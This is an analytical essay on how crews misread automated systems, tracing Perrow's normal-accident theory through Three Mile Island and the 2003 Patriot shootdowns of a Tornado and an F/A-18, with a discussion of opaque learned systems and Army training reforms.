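# Operators' mental models of opaque military AI: why crews misread it, and whether explanation or training helps

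## Perrow's claim and the crew at Three Mile Island

Armed forces use automated weapons and AI decision aids that detect, classify and sometimes engage targets while a human crew watches. This is a form of supervisory control, in which a person monitors an automated process and intervenes when it errs. It works only if the crew can tell that the machine is wrong in time to stop it. Crews judge this using a mental model, a working picture of how the system behaves that helps them predict and explain its actions. American crews working with such systems shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 and again in 2024. Researchers have tried to improve crews' mental models with displays that explain a machine's output or with training in when to doubt it.

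*Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, is an influential account of how competent operators come to misread a machine. Perrow argued that the control-room crew in the 1979 nuclear accident in Pennsylvania had acted sensibly on a wrong picture of the plant. He thought better training and equipment could make such accidents rarer but could never rule them out. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) developed the argument around two properties of technical systems. Interactive complexity means that parts of a system can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that the system lacks slack, so a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. The reactor at Three Mile Island was tightly coupled because its steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, against 15 or 30 minutes in the other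 makers' designs that Perrow used for comparison.

A system with both properties will sooner or later have what Perrow called a normal accident. "Normal" here means inevitable, though such accidents may be rare. Ohio University's *Book Review* of the 1984 book quotes his remark that "it is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." He counted "military adventures" among the high-risk systems. Writers still dispute whether the 2003 shootdowns by Patriot missile batteries were normal accidents.

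### The control room on 28 March 1979

High pressure kept the water in the Three Mile Island reactor liquid far above its ordinary boiling point. In the steam generators, this hot water boiled water in a separate circuit, and the steam drove the turbine. The pressuriser, a tank of water and steam, kept the pressure in the reactor's circuit steady. Operators had no instrument that measured the water level in the core directly, so they watched the level in the pressuriser instead. They had learned that if that level was high enough, there was enough water, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979).

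Just after four in the morning, the pumps that fed the steam generators stopped. The turbine shut down automatically, the reactor's coolant grew hotter and expanded, and a relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened, as designed, to reduce the pressure. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction, but radioactive decay kept producing heat. Five seconds later the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open. In the first 100 minutes the reactor lost about 32,000 gallons of coolant, over a third of the total, through this valve and through a line the operators were using to drain what they thought was surplus water.

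A light on the control panel led the crew to believe that the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that a signal to close had gone to the valve, not the valve's actual position. The crew's belief was still reasonable. The light had been installed because the same valve had stuck open in an incident a year earlier, so it appeared to show whether the valve had closed. The crew also expected the valve to be closed, since until then the plant had behaved as it normally did after a turbine shutdown.

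Edward Frederick and Craig Faust, the two operators in the room when the first alarm sounded, faced more than 100 alarms within minutes and could not suppress the unimportant ones. Two valves on the emergency water lines to the steam generators were shut when they should have been open, and a yellow maintenance tag covered the light for one of them. Faust found and opened both after eight minutes. The delay made no significant difference to the outcome, but the closed valves were a real, separate fault that took up some of the crew's attention.

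Two minutes into the accident, two large pumps automatically began forcing about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. This was high-pressure injection, the emergency cooling that could have made up for the leak. But the water level in the pressuriser was rising, and the operators concluded that the reactor had plenty of water and would soon have too much. At first the level rose because more water was going in than was leaking out, and because the coolant was heating up and expanding. But after five and a half minutes, the pressure had dropped so far that water in the core began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the reading climbed as the core emptied. Nothing in the crew's experience had prepared them for this. George Kunder, a technical superintendent who arrived at 4.45, testified that he had never seen a high pressuriser level together with low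 pressure. "They have always performed consistently," he said.

About two and a half minutes after injection began, Frederick shut down one pump and throttled the other, which cut the flow to below 100 gallons a minute. He was afraid of the plant "going solid", which means that water fills the whole circuit, including the pressuriser, and leaves no cushion of steam. Operators had learned to avoid this because it makes pressure hard to control and can damage the system. The decision therefore followed from both the crew's training and the reading in front of them. But the President's Commission concluded that if they had left injection alone, the core would have escaped damage despite the stuck valve.

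Some signs contradicted the crew's diagnosis. The pressure was falling while the coolant temperature held steady, a combination that points to a leak. The pipe from the relief valve was hot, and under a written procedure, 200°F there indicated an open valve. But a small leak had kept that pipe near 200°F for some time, and William Zewe, the shift supervisor, attributed the extra heat to the valve's brief and proper opening at the start. He remembered a reading of around 230°F, but the recorded data went up to 285°F. Water collected in the sump of the reactor building, and the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam along with water. The crew shut the pumps down to prevent damage, which ended the forced flow of water through the core.

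At 6.22, two hours and 22 minutes into the accident, the operators closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. It is unclear who thought of it. A representative of Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, had asked about the backup valve by telephone shortly after six. Frederick credited a supervisor who was arriving for the next shift, but also testified that the crew could think of nothing else to try. If the idea came from the caller or the new supervisor, it came from someone who had not spent two hours assuming that the relief valve was shut. Even then, nobody restored full injection for almost another hour, and by 6.48 as much as two-thirds of the core's height may have been above the water.

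### Perrow's argument

Perrow argued that when several small faults interact out of sight, the readings they produce can have more than one explanation. A rising pressuriser level was consistent with both too much water and a boiling core, and the crew had no direct measurement to distinguish the two. Perrow wrote that operators faced with such readings "assume something else is happening, something that they understand, and act accordingly." One supervisor testified that he thought the crew had known they were experiencing something different, but had based each decision on something they knew about.

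Perrow thought the operators' training also made them less likely to consider a novel fault. The industry drilled them in "design-based accidents", in which one thing fails and a backup takes over. It left out accidents with several failures at once because the possible combinations are nearly limitless. Crews therefore learned to look for a single familiar fault. This matters for any proposal to correct misdiagnosis with more training, because practice on known failures also strengthens the habit of diagnosing known failures.

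Operators then fit later signs to the explanation they have chosen. According to the Ohio University review, a tentative choice brings a mental model, and if the first few results match, people tend to forget that the choice was tentative. When later results contradict the model, people find them mysterious but don't doubt the model. At Three Mile Island, hydrogen produced by the overheated core burned in the reactor building, causing a sharp pressure spike that set off a safety system. The operators dismissed the spike as a possible instrument fault. Perrow found their conclusion "not unreasonable", since instruments were failing that day. He borrowed a line from the organisational theorist Karl Weick, "I'll see it when I believe it", and suspected that the operators had similarly read the drain pipe's temperature as 230°F because 285°F would have made no sense to them.

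Perrow called most operator errors in normal accidents "retrospective errors" because they can be recognized as mistakes only afterwards. A member of the inquiry remarked that operators have to decide whether to cut back injection before they can know that cutting it is wrong, and an engineer from the manufacturer agreed. The important readings are already picked out in the manufacturer's log of the accident, which is accurate to a tenth of a second, but the crew had them mixed in with everything else. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) took it as a premise of their research that people who know how an episode ended judge the decisions in it differently.

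Perrow argues that operators of ordinary competence, in that control room and with those instruments, were likely to misread the plant. He also makes a claim about systems, that an accident of this sort was bound to happen somewhere. A critic can reject the claim about systems and still accept the one about operators, which is roughly where the main objections lead.

### Objections from Hopkins and Leveson

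In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that it was not, because management failures, particularly in communicating information, readily explain the accident. He also held that Perrow's theory fits relatively few accidents. Much in the history of earlier warnings supports him. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The pressuriser level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators cut back injection, as the crew at Three Mile Island later did. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memorandum that at full power the event could well have uncovered the core. His warning passed between departments for months, until a colleague asked the responsible manager about it at the water cooler and was told offhandedly that there was no problem.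 An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, analysed the same combination of rising level and falling pressure, and his report reached both the manufacturer and the regulator. According to the President's Commission, neither notified the utilities.

Perrow had answered this objection twenty years before Hopkins raised it. He pointed out that utilities sent the regulator about 2,000 event reports a year, and that alarms always outnumber accidents. Investigators can identify the crucial memorandum because they know which accident followed, so he called such warnings "socially constructed". Experts also disagreed about what the warning should say. Some at Babcock & Wilcox feared that leaving injection on would take the plant solid. The company sent out new instructions after the accident, but they proved dangerous at another plant, and it went back to something closer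 to the old ones. And a rule to keep injection running during a loss of coolant helps only a crew that knows it is losing coolant.

This reply is convincing about warnings in general but weaker about this one. Relief valves had already stuck open nine times at plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors. A sensor on the valve would probably have corrected the crew's false belief that it had closed, which their other false beliefs depended on, and engineers could have fitted one without foreseeing the whole accident.

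Davis-Besse also counts against the idea that nobody can understand such events while they are happening. The first 20 minutes there were virtually identical to those at Three Mile Island, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TMI operators did what they were trained to do*, and then an operator, Mike Derivan, realised what was happening and acted on it. He had much the same misleading signs to work with, but he had more time, because the plant was running at only 9 per cent of its power and its core gave off far less heat. It is hard to tell from one comparison how much of the difference was due to Derivan and how much to the extra time.

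Nancy Leveson, Nicolas Dulac and colleagues (2009) argued in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that complexity and coupling are largely matters of design choice. Perrow had classified whole industries, placing nuclear weapons, aircraft and military early warning among the complex and tightly coupled. Yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and commercial aircraft crash very rarely, while refineries and chemical plants, which belong to a sector he had placed at the safer end, have many accidents. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred an industry's complexity from its accident record, which would make the scheme circular. Leveson and her colleagues wanted to classify individual designs instead. They argued that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately kept it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and enough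 distance between aircraft for a controller to correct a mistake. They thought researchers on high-reliability organisations, who credit the practices of the people in such systems, had overlooked this.

Leveson's group also conceded that interactions in some designs "go beyond engineers' ability to understand and manage intellectually" and that operators find such designs harder to manage in a crisis. Backup equipment adds complexity. Simple, loosely coupled designs are often less efficient and may not do the job the customer wants. Perrow, in turn, moved towards the group's position. In The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents* he traced the trouble to designs that put efficiency and speed first, and wrote that an equally complex system made of separate modules can stop a failure from cascading. The remaining dispute is mostly over whether the people who commission a system will pay for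 slack, and a weapon that has to react to an incoming missile within seconds leaves little room for it.

Leveson's group and Hopkins may well be right that someone outside the control room could have prevented this accident years earlier, but that does not make the crew's reading of their panel any less reasonable. Leveson's view of operators is close to Perrow's. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), she wrote that many recent accidents blamed on operator error would be more accurately labeled as the result of flawed system and interface design.

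### Learned systems and opacity

Investigators of the 1979 accident could follow the wiring behind the panel light and explain exactly why it had misled the crew. Ordinary software allows the same kind of explanation. Leveson and colleagues describe how the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft crashed although each component worked as specified. Its software treated spurious signals from the unfolding landing legs as a sign of touchdown and shut off the engines too early. Because engineers had written that rule, other engineers could find it.

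A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data rather than from rules that engineers wrote. Such systems are often opaque, meaning that their users, and sometimes their makers, cannot trace why they gave an output. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) takes the military as its main example and distinguishes two senses of opacity. A system is opaque in practice when someone with the right knowledge could follow any single step, but the model has too many connections and numerical weights to go through, or its developers retrain and replace it every few weeks, before anyone has finished reviewing it. A system is opaque in principle when nobody, including its developers, is in a position to trace it. This can happen because its inner layers correspond to nothing that people can identify, or because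 nobody can tell which parts of the program came from human instructions and which from patterns in the data. Wood and Rebera hold that virtually all systems that learn from large datasets are opaque in both senses, while programs built from explicit rules are generally transparent.

The boundary between opacity in principle and opacity in practice is not firm. Wood and Rebera list mathematics or natural laws that people may not know yet among the causes of opacity in principle, and new methods could turn some of those cases into opacity in practice. The difference hardly matters to a crew in the middle of an engagement, since they could not trace the output in the time available either way. It matters more between engagements, because engineers given months can work through a system that is opaque only in practice, find out what went wrong and give the next crew a better picture of it.

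Three Mile Island was opaque in practice. The plant baffled its crew for hours, but engineers later explained most of what had happened valve by valve. Perrow assumes this kind of explanation when he says that the error comes to light afterwards, and every remedy the industry adopted, from new instructions to design changes, depended on it. After an accident with a learned system, investigators may be able to establish that the output was wrong but not why, and the next crew would then start with much the same mental model as the last.

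A supervisor may still be able to catch an error without knowing its cause. Wood and Rebera describe an object-recognition system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A human who reviews the video sees no weapon and overrules the system, without knowing what misled it. The check works because the human has separate evidence and time to look at it. If the same system is inside a weapon that selects and engages its own targets beyond radio range, nobody can make the check. Perrow's operators had a true explanation to find, and Derivan found it in 20 minutes. It remains to be seen how Perrow's claim applies to military crews when nobody can trace the reasons for an output at all.

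## The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the first two weeks of the invasion of Iraq, American crews operating Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft. On the night of 22 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado, killing both men aboard. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq, killing its pilot. American Patriot units made eleven engagements in the war, so 18 per cent were fratricides, the military term for attacks on one's own or allied forces. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, called that rate unacceptable in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), a review of how well the Army had fitted the system to its operators.

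The other nine engagements were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or loss of life. Crews therefore had some reason to trust Patriot in the spring of 2003.

The public record of the shootdowns is incomplete because the Army's board of inquiry and the Defense Science Board both classified their full reports. Hawley's team read inquiry documents in 2004 for a study an Army general had requested, and much of what outsiders know about the F/A-18 shootdown comes from Hawley.

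### Semi-automatic and automatic modes

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station where the operators sit, and missile launchers. A battalion headquarters directs several batteries. The computer follows each object the radar detects and classifies it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. In semi-automatic mode, the system does not fire unless an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

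In semi-automatic mode, Patriot does not fire while operators are still working out what a track is, but in automatic mode the launch goes ahead unless they stop it. To prevent a mistaken engagement, they have to notice that something is wrong, become sure enough to overrule the computer, and act before it fires, often after many uneventful hours. Hawley adds that automatic mode is close to all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement once it has begun.

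The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American anti-ballistic-missile system that was briefly in service in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to fight the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where commanders would have tolerated a great deal of risk. Patriot works lower down, in crowded skies where tracks are much more likely to be misidentified. Hawley took part in early studies that found Patriot's engagement rules too "brittle" for use against ordinary aircraft, meaning that they handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode.

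That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when crews switched to automatic mode to fire at Iraqi Scuds because an engagement with a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for a person to run step by step. Some crews reported near misses with friendly aircraft, but none was hit, and the Army came home with great confidence in the system. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 urging caution about automatic mode, but by his own account it had no effect. In 2003 the operating protocol was still "largely automatic", according to the Defense Science Board, which thought this suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the conditions in Iraq. Patriot's role in that war was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against missiles aimed at its radars, but it had no general air defence role.

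### The Tornado, 22 March

The battery that shot down the Tornado was mainly protecting ground troops from ballistic missiles. It had engaged one the day before, according to the aviation publication FlightGlobal, and its newly trained operators were monitoring up to 50 tracks. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent at 2.48 a.m. local time. The Patriot crew's screen showed a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming directly at them.

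The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a British board of inquiry, explains why the symbol appeared. Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply from an identification transponder. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on the many types available around the world, and an aircraft descending towards its runway met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq.

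The Tornado did not reply because of a fault in the aircraft. In identification friend or foe, or IFF, a radio signal queries an aircraft and its transponder answers with a code. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted version called Mode 1, and the Tornado also had an encrypted version called Mode 4. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any interrogation during the mission. The likeliest explanation was a power failure of a kind that might not show up in the cockpit. The airmen had a procedure for returning without IFF, but to use it they had to know that IFF had failed. They too were wrong about the state of their equipment, because the switches, like the panel light at Three Mile Island, showed what it had been set to do and not whether it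 was doing it.

The battery interrogated the track and received no answer. The lack of an answer was already one of the grounds for classifying the track as hostile, so anyone who took it as a further reason to believe the symbol was counting the same evidence twice. Mode 1 might have provided a separate check, but the battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The board held that the missing codes made the accident more likely, though a complete power failure in the transponder would presumably have disabled Mode 1 as well.

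The battery was working on its own because its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. It reached its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. With better connections, the crew could have asked someone else about the track. The board thought that the weak connection might have contributed to the missing codes, and that a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The Defense Science Board found the same weakness across the force, and said a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot, AWACS radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships lacked the links to share data and match up their tracks, though planners tended to assume that they did both.

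The crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. To decide correctly, they would have had to consider that the track might be a friendly aircraft whose transponder wasn't working and which happened to be descending on a path like a missile's. Their training had focused on generic threats instead of false alarms and had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew fired in accordance with the rules of engagement, which let the battery fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile.

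According to the Ministry of Defence summary, if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would therefore have served them better than any diagnosis they could have made in a minute. But it is hard to tell people to wait when they believe a missile is about to hit them, and if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them. The self-defence rule had already settled this trade-off in favour of protecting the battery, and the board concluded that the rule was not robust enough to protect friendly aircraft.

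US Central Command, the American headquarters responsible for the war, also investigated. It found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent, and it disciplined no one, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Its officials attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British board listed seven other contributory factors, including Patriot's criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training and the planning of aircraft routes. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British account is more convincing because the transponder failure alone does not explain the misidentification. Patriot's criteria also had to be very broad for the computer to classify a silent, descending aircraft as a missile.

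### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units stayed in automatic mode but began keeping their launchers in standby. The computer could still track and classify, but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Hawley believes commanders wanted a "second look" at a track before letting the system shoot.

On 2 April two F/A-18s were near Karbala, in central Iraq, returning to the aircraft carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to its command centre, which marked the report as a missile track. Seconds later a battery closer to the front also reported a missile, and judged that the missile was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's summary of its inquiry, which found that the matching reports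 had made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

There was no missile, and Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference from radar. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, explains in *Machine Failing* (2024) that when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a "ghost track", the trajectory of a ballistic missile that did not exist. If that happened near Karbala, the two batteries' reports were not independent. The operators took the agreement between the reports as confirmation, but the presence of more than one radar may have caused the error. The Post noted that Central Command's summary did not explain how crews mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile.

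The tactical director, who directed the batteries' fire from the command centre, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only meant to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and their computers already held a track that they had classified as one. Only the launchers' standby status was preventing a launch, and when the order ended that status, the first available launcher fired.

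Hawley doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft. They were shooting at a false track. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer Patriot missile that destroys its target by colliding with it and uses its own seeker late in flight. There was no ballistic missile where the track had led the interceptor, and its seeker locked on to the nearby F/A-18 instead. On this account, even an operator who wondered whether the track was a friendly aircraft would have been asking the wrong question, because the track corresponded to nothing in the sky.

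Under the standby measure, an order to ready the launchers also fired them if a missile track was on the screen. A director would mostly want launchers ready when a missile seemed to be coming, so an order worded as a preparation had in effect become the decision to shoot. Switching the batteries to semi-automatic before readying the launchers would have kept preparing and firing separate, although Hawley considers that mode inadequate against ballistic missiles. The second look added a pause, but the only new evidence to arrive was another report of the same false track.

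Hawley says that the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or did not remember it in the heat of the moment. In the first case, a briefing could have filled the gap in the director's mental model. Another briefing might not have helped in the second case, because the director already had an adequate mental model but could not use it in the few seconds available.

Accounts of the order differ. The Washington Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a copy of an NBC News report on the same summary, quotes the summary as saying that the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", after which two interceptors launched. That fits Hawley's version better. But the summary also says that the staff had to launch a countermissile quickly, so they may have expected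 to fire within moments anyway. It adds that soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but doesn't say how. If those procedures included a check of the batteries' mode, following them might have saved the aircraft.

Patriot's computer in 2003 applied hand-written rules rather than learned ones, so the opacity of machine learning played no part in either shootdown. Investigators could afterwards say which criteria the Tornado had met and why an order to ready the launchers had started an engagement. The crews still misread the system because they had too little time and independent evidence, and did not have in mind how some of its parts were connected.

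### False alarms among 41,000 flights

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the war, and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. With so many more aircraft than missiles, a large share of the missiles a computer reports can actually be aircraft, even if it almost never mistakes an aircraft for a missile.

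Suppose that Patriot classified one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile, a hypothetical rate chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and recognised all nine real missiles. Over 41,000 friendly sorties, it would have raised about four false alarms, for a total of about 13 alarms. The computer would have handled 99.99 per cent of friendly sorties correctly, but a crew looking at a missile symbol would still have faced a 31 per cent chance that it was not a real missile.

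The result depends heavily on the assumed rate, as the table shows. All four rates in it are assumptions.

| Assumed rate of false alarms | False alarms in 41,000 sorties | Real missiles | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 sorties | 0.4 | 9 | 4% |
| 1 in 20,000 sorties | 2 | 9 | 19% |
| 1 in 10,000 sorties | 4 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 sorties | 41 | 9 | 82% |

The two shootdowns alone come to about one false alarm per 20,000 sorties. That is a minimum, since it leaves out any false alarm on which nobody fired. Ding reports that pilots were afraid to fly in airspace covered by Patriots because the radars locked on to their aircraft so often. Two days after the Tornado was lost, an American F-16 pilot who believed a Patriot radar had targeted him fired a missile at the battery and damaged its radar. A radar lock is not the same as a false classification, but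 these reports make it hard to believe that the computer made only two mistakes.

The odds were probably worse for the crew that shot at the Tornado. That crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, but all nine real missiles in the eleven engagements Hawley counted were ballistic missiles.

Counting by sortie also understates how reliable the equipment would have to be. About 60 Patriot units were in the field, and the Defense Science Board estimated that they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the true figure was two million, four false alarms would mean one error in every 500,000 observations. Peacetime tests can reveal this kind of error, as Patriot's did, but they are unlikely to run long enough to measure how often it happens. A crew's experience is no better a guide, because operators can watch thousands of correct classifications without seeing a false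 one.

A crew that knew the odds still could not have told which alarms were false. If it had refused to fire at any of the 13 in the example, it would have spared four friendly tracks and let nine missiles through. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, did something close to this by withdrawing their authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved. No more missiles came, but according to Hawley the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such approval.

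### The dispute over cause

The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case because, it held, the director had enough evidence after the launch to terminate the engagement and should have done so. Hawley calls this an obvious example of hindsight bias, and what is known about the timing supports him. Navy officials told the father of the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, that his son had seen the missiles launch and reported it by radio. According to the father, the missiles destroyed the aircraft less than ten seconds later. In that time the director would have had to realize that the launchers had fired without an order, begin to doubt a track that two batteries had reported, and get an abort order through. A director who still believed the track would also have seen no reason to stop the missiles.

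The violation of launch procedures is a better ground for criticism than the failure to abort, but the published summary gives too little detail to show how serious the violation was. Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted, so the reprimand apparently went no further. The board also criticised the training of Patriot crews as too limited for so lethal a weapon, so it did not place all the blame on one person.

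Hawley argues that incidents like the two shootdowns are normal accidents in Perrow's sense. The F/A-18 shootdown fits closely: radars interfered with one another, a precaution changed the effect of a routine order, and an aircraft was flying where the interceptor arrived. Nobody on duty could see how these things were connected, and once the launchers were ready, there was no time left to find out.

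The Tornado shootdown fits less well. The engagement was tightly coupled, with a minute between the symbol's appearance and the decision, but the most important faults were known before the war. Operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but according to Hawley's review, this information never reached crew training or operating procedures. Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that no one had found the resolve to fix it. Perrow's defence of those who missed the warnings before Three Mile Island is weaker here, because these warnings came from tests and exercises with the equipment itself and concerned the functions that later failed.

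There is also a tension in Hawley's position. He was not surprised by the shootdowns, and a specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war. An accident does not sound inevitable if someone predicted it eleven years earlier and recommended a way to avoid it. Hawley answers that researchers are very good at predicting the kinds of error people will make with a system but very poor at predicting when or how often. He is therefore best read as claiming that if an army relies on brittle automation and leaves its crews to catch the mistakes, some mistakes will get through. That is plausible, but it means the accidents resulted from a decision the Army could have made differently, and Leveson's group made the same point about Perrow's theory in general.

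Ding traces that decision back to the way the US military buys software. Under the waterfall model, the buyer fixes the requirements, and the contractor then designs, builds, tests and delivers the system. Operators have little say until the testing stage, when basic changes cost too much. Ding argues that this leads to accidents because developers produce confusing displays, do not learn how crews will use the equipment, and leave known faults in place.

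His clearest illustration is an earlier Patriot failure. In 1991 a battery failed to intercept a Scud that hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. Army investigators traced the failure to a software timing error that made tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists had already written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. They would have learned that crews did this if they had talked to them.

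Ding traces the problems behind the 2003 shootdowns back to at least 1985, when Raytheon won a contract to modernise Patriot's software. Government auditors found that, in earlier stages of Patriot's development, the Army had gone ahead with production even though tests had identified major problems. Ding thinks that earlier feedback from operators could have led to targeting rules that crews could adapt to the threats in a particular war. The British board similarly complained that the Tornado had met criteria meant to cover anti-radiation missiles from anywhere in the world. Ding also doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference, because they would have had just as little time and information to overrule the computer.

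Much of the Tornado case falls outside Ding's explanation. Raytheon's software development did not cause the delay in the battery's communications equipment, the loss of power to a British aircraft's transponder, or the planning of return routes without regard to where the batteries stood. Ding places the friend-or-foe problem at the centre of the case and describes the technology as Raytheon's, citing the Defense Science Board, but the board wrote in its public summary that the shortfall in combat identification went beyond Patriot. The developers also knew about the misclassifications, because tests had revealed them. Ding can answer that the tests came too late to redo the design, but then the Army's willingness to field a system with known faults is at least as much to blame as the lack of input from operators.

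Ding concedes that, in the F/A-18 case, the idea of a normal accident best fits the ghost tracks, since developers would have had difficulty discovering them. The idea also fits the standby measure, which no developer could have tested because Patriot units adopted it in the middle of the war. Ding's argument is more useful for explaining why the units needed that measure. Automatic mode gave commanders almost no way to pause an engagement. Hawley, the source of much of Ding's evidence about Patriot, had noticed this weakness long before. With a separate control for holding fire, commanders would not have had to use the launchers' status for that purpose.

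## What the Army changed in Patriot crews and training

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander of Fort Bliss in Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to make Patriot operators vigilant at the right time, when their job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley led the team that took on the question. The team read the inquiry documents, watched crews train and interviewed people who knew the system. It reported in October 2004, then spent five years helping the air defence branch act on some of its advice. The reforms are a rough field test of whether training can help crews recognise when the system is wrong, although they were not designed as an experiment.

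### The laboratory's diagnosis

*Not by widgets alone*, Hawley's 2011 article in Armed Forces Journal, set out the team's diagnosis. Patriot's designers had automated every function they could without considering the effect on the people supervising the system, a practice Hawley called "undisciplined automation". Operators were left to watch engagements and override the computer when its logic was wrong. The crews showed automation bias, which is unwarranted reliance on a machine's output over other available evidence. Hawley thought their training and commanders had encouraged it. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had also shortened training and put less experienced people in the crews.

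Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, described the operators' position as a Catch-22. An army automates a task because a computer can do it better than a person, and then relies on a person to notice when the computer does it badly.

The team recommended that the Army give operators effective control over engagements and reconsider how much expertise the job required. The Defense Science Board made similar recommendations, and also wanted crews to practise on confusing scenarios that included events nobody had briefed them on.

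### Drills and expertise

The Army's board of inquiry had criticised Patriot training for its "rote drills". Drills work well for setting up equipment, where soldiers perform the same steps in the same order every time, but an air battle has no fixed order. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, warned that a trainee could meet the standard for every separate task and still be "clueless" about how to fight an air battle. Experts they interviewed said that the entry-level certificate for Patriot crews amounted to a "learners permit". According to Hawley and Mares, a crew with that certificate could handle situations in which things were what they appeared to be. Both tracks that led to the shootdowns appeared to be something they were not.

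The team defined expertise as enough technical and tactical knowledge to think critically about a situation that no drill covers. Such thinking depends on a good mental model. Operators without one follow instructions without knowing why and don't know what to do when something unexpected happens. Hawley and colleagues added that trainees will form a mental model even if no one teaches them one, and that a model formed this way may be wrong. The Navy had reached a similar view after the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. More than ten years of research led it to conclude that crews using the Aegis combat system needed practice making decisions outside routine drills.

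Hawley and Mares used psychologist Gary Klein's model to explain how experts decide quickly. An expert recognises a familiar pattern from cues in the situation and recalls actions that have worked before. The expert then uses a mental model of the system to imagine how an action would turn out before choosing. But the same process can mislead experienced people, as it did at Three Mile Island. Expertise protects against this mistake only if the expert has seen enough failures to recognise one, or notices that some cues do not fit the pattern.

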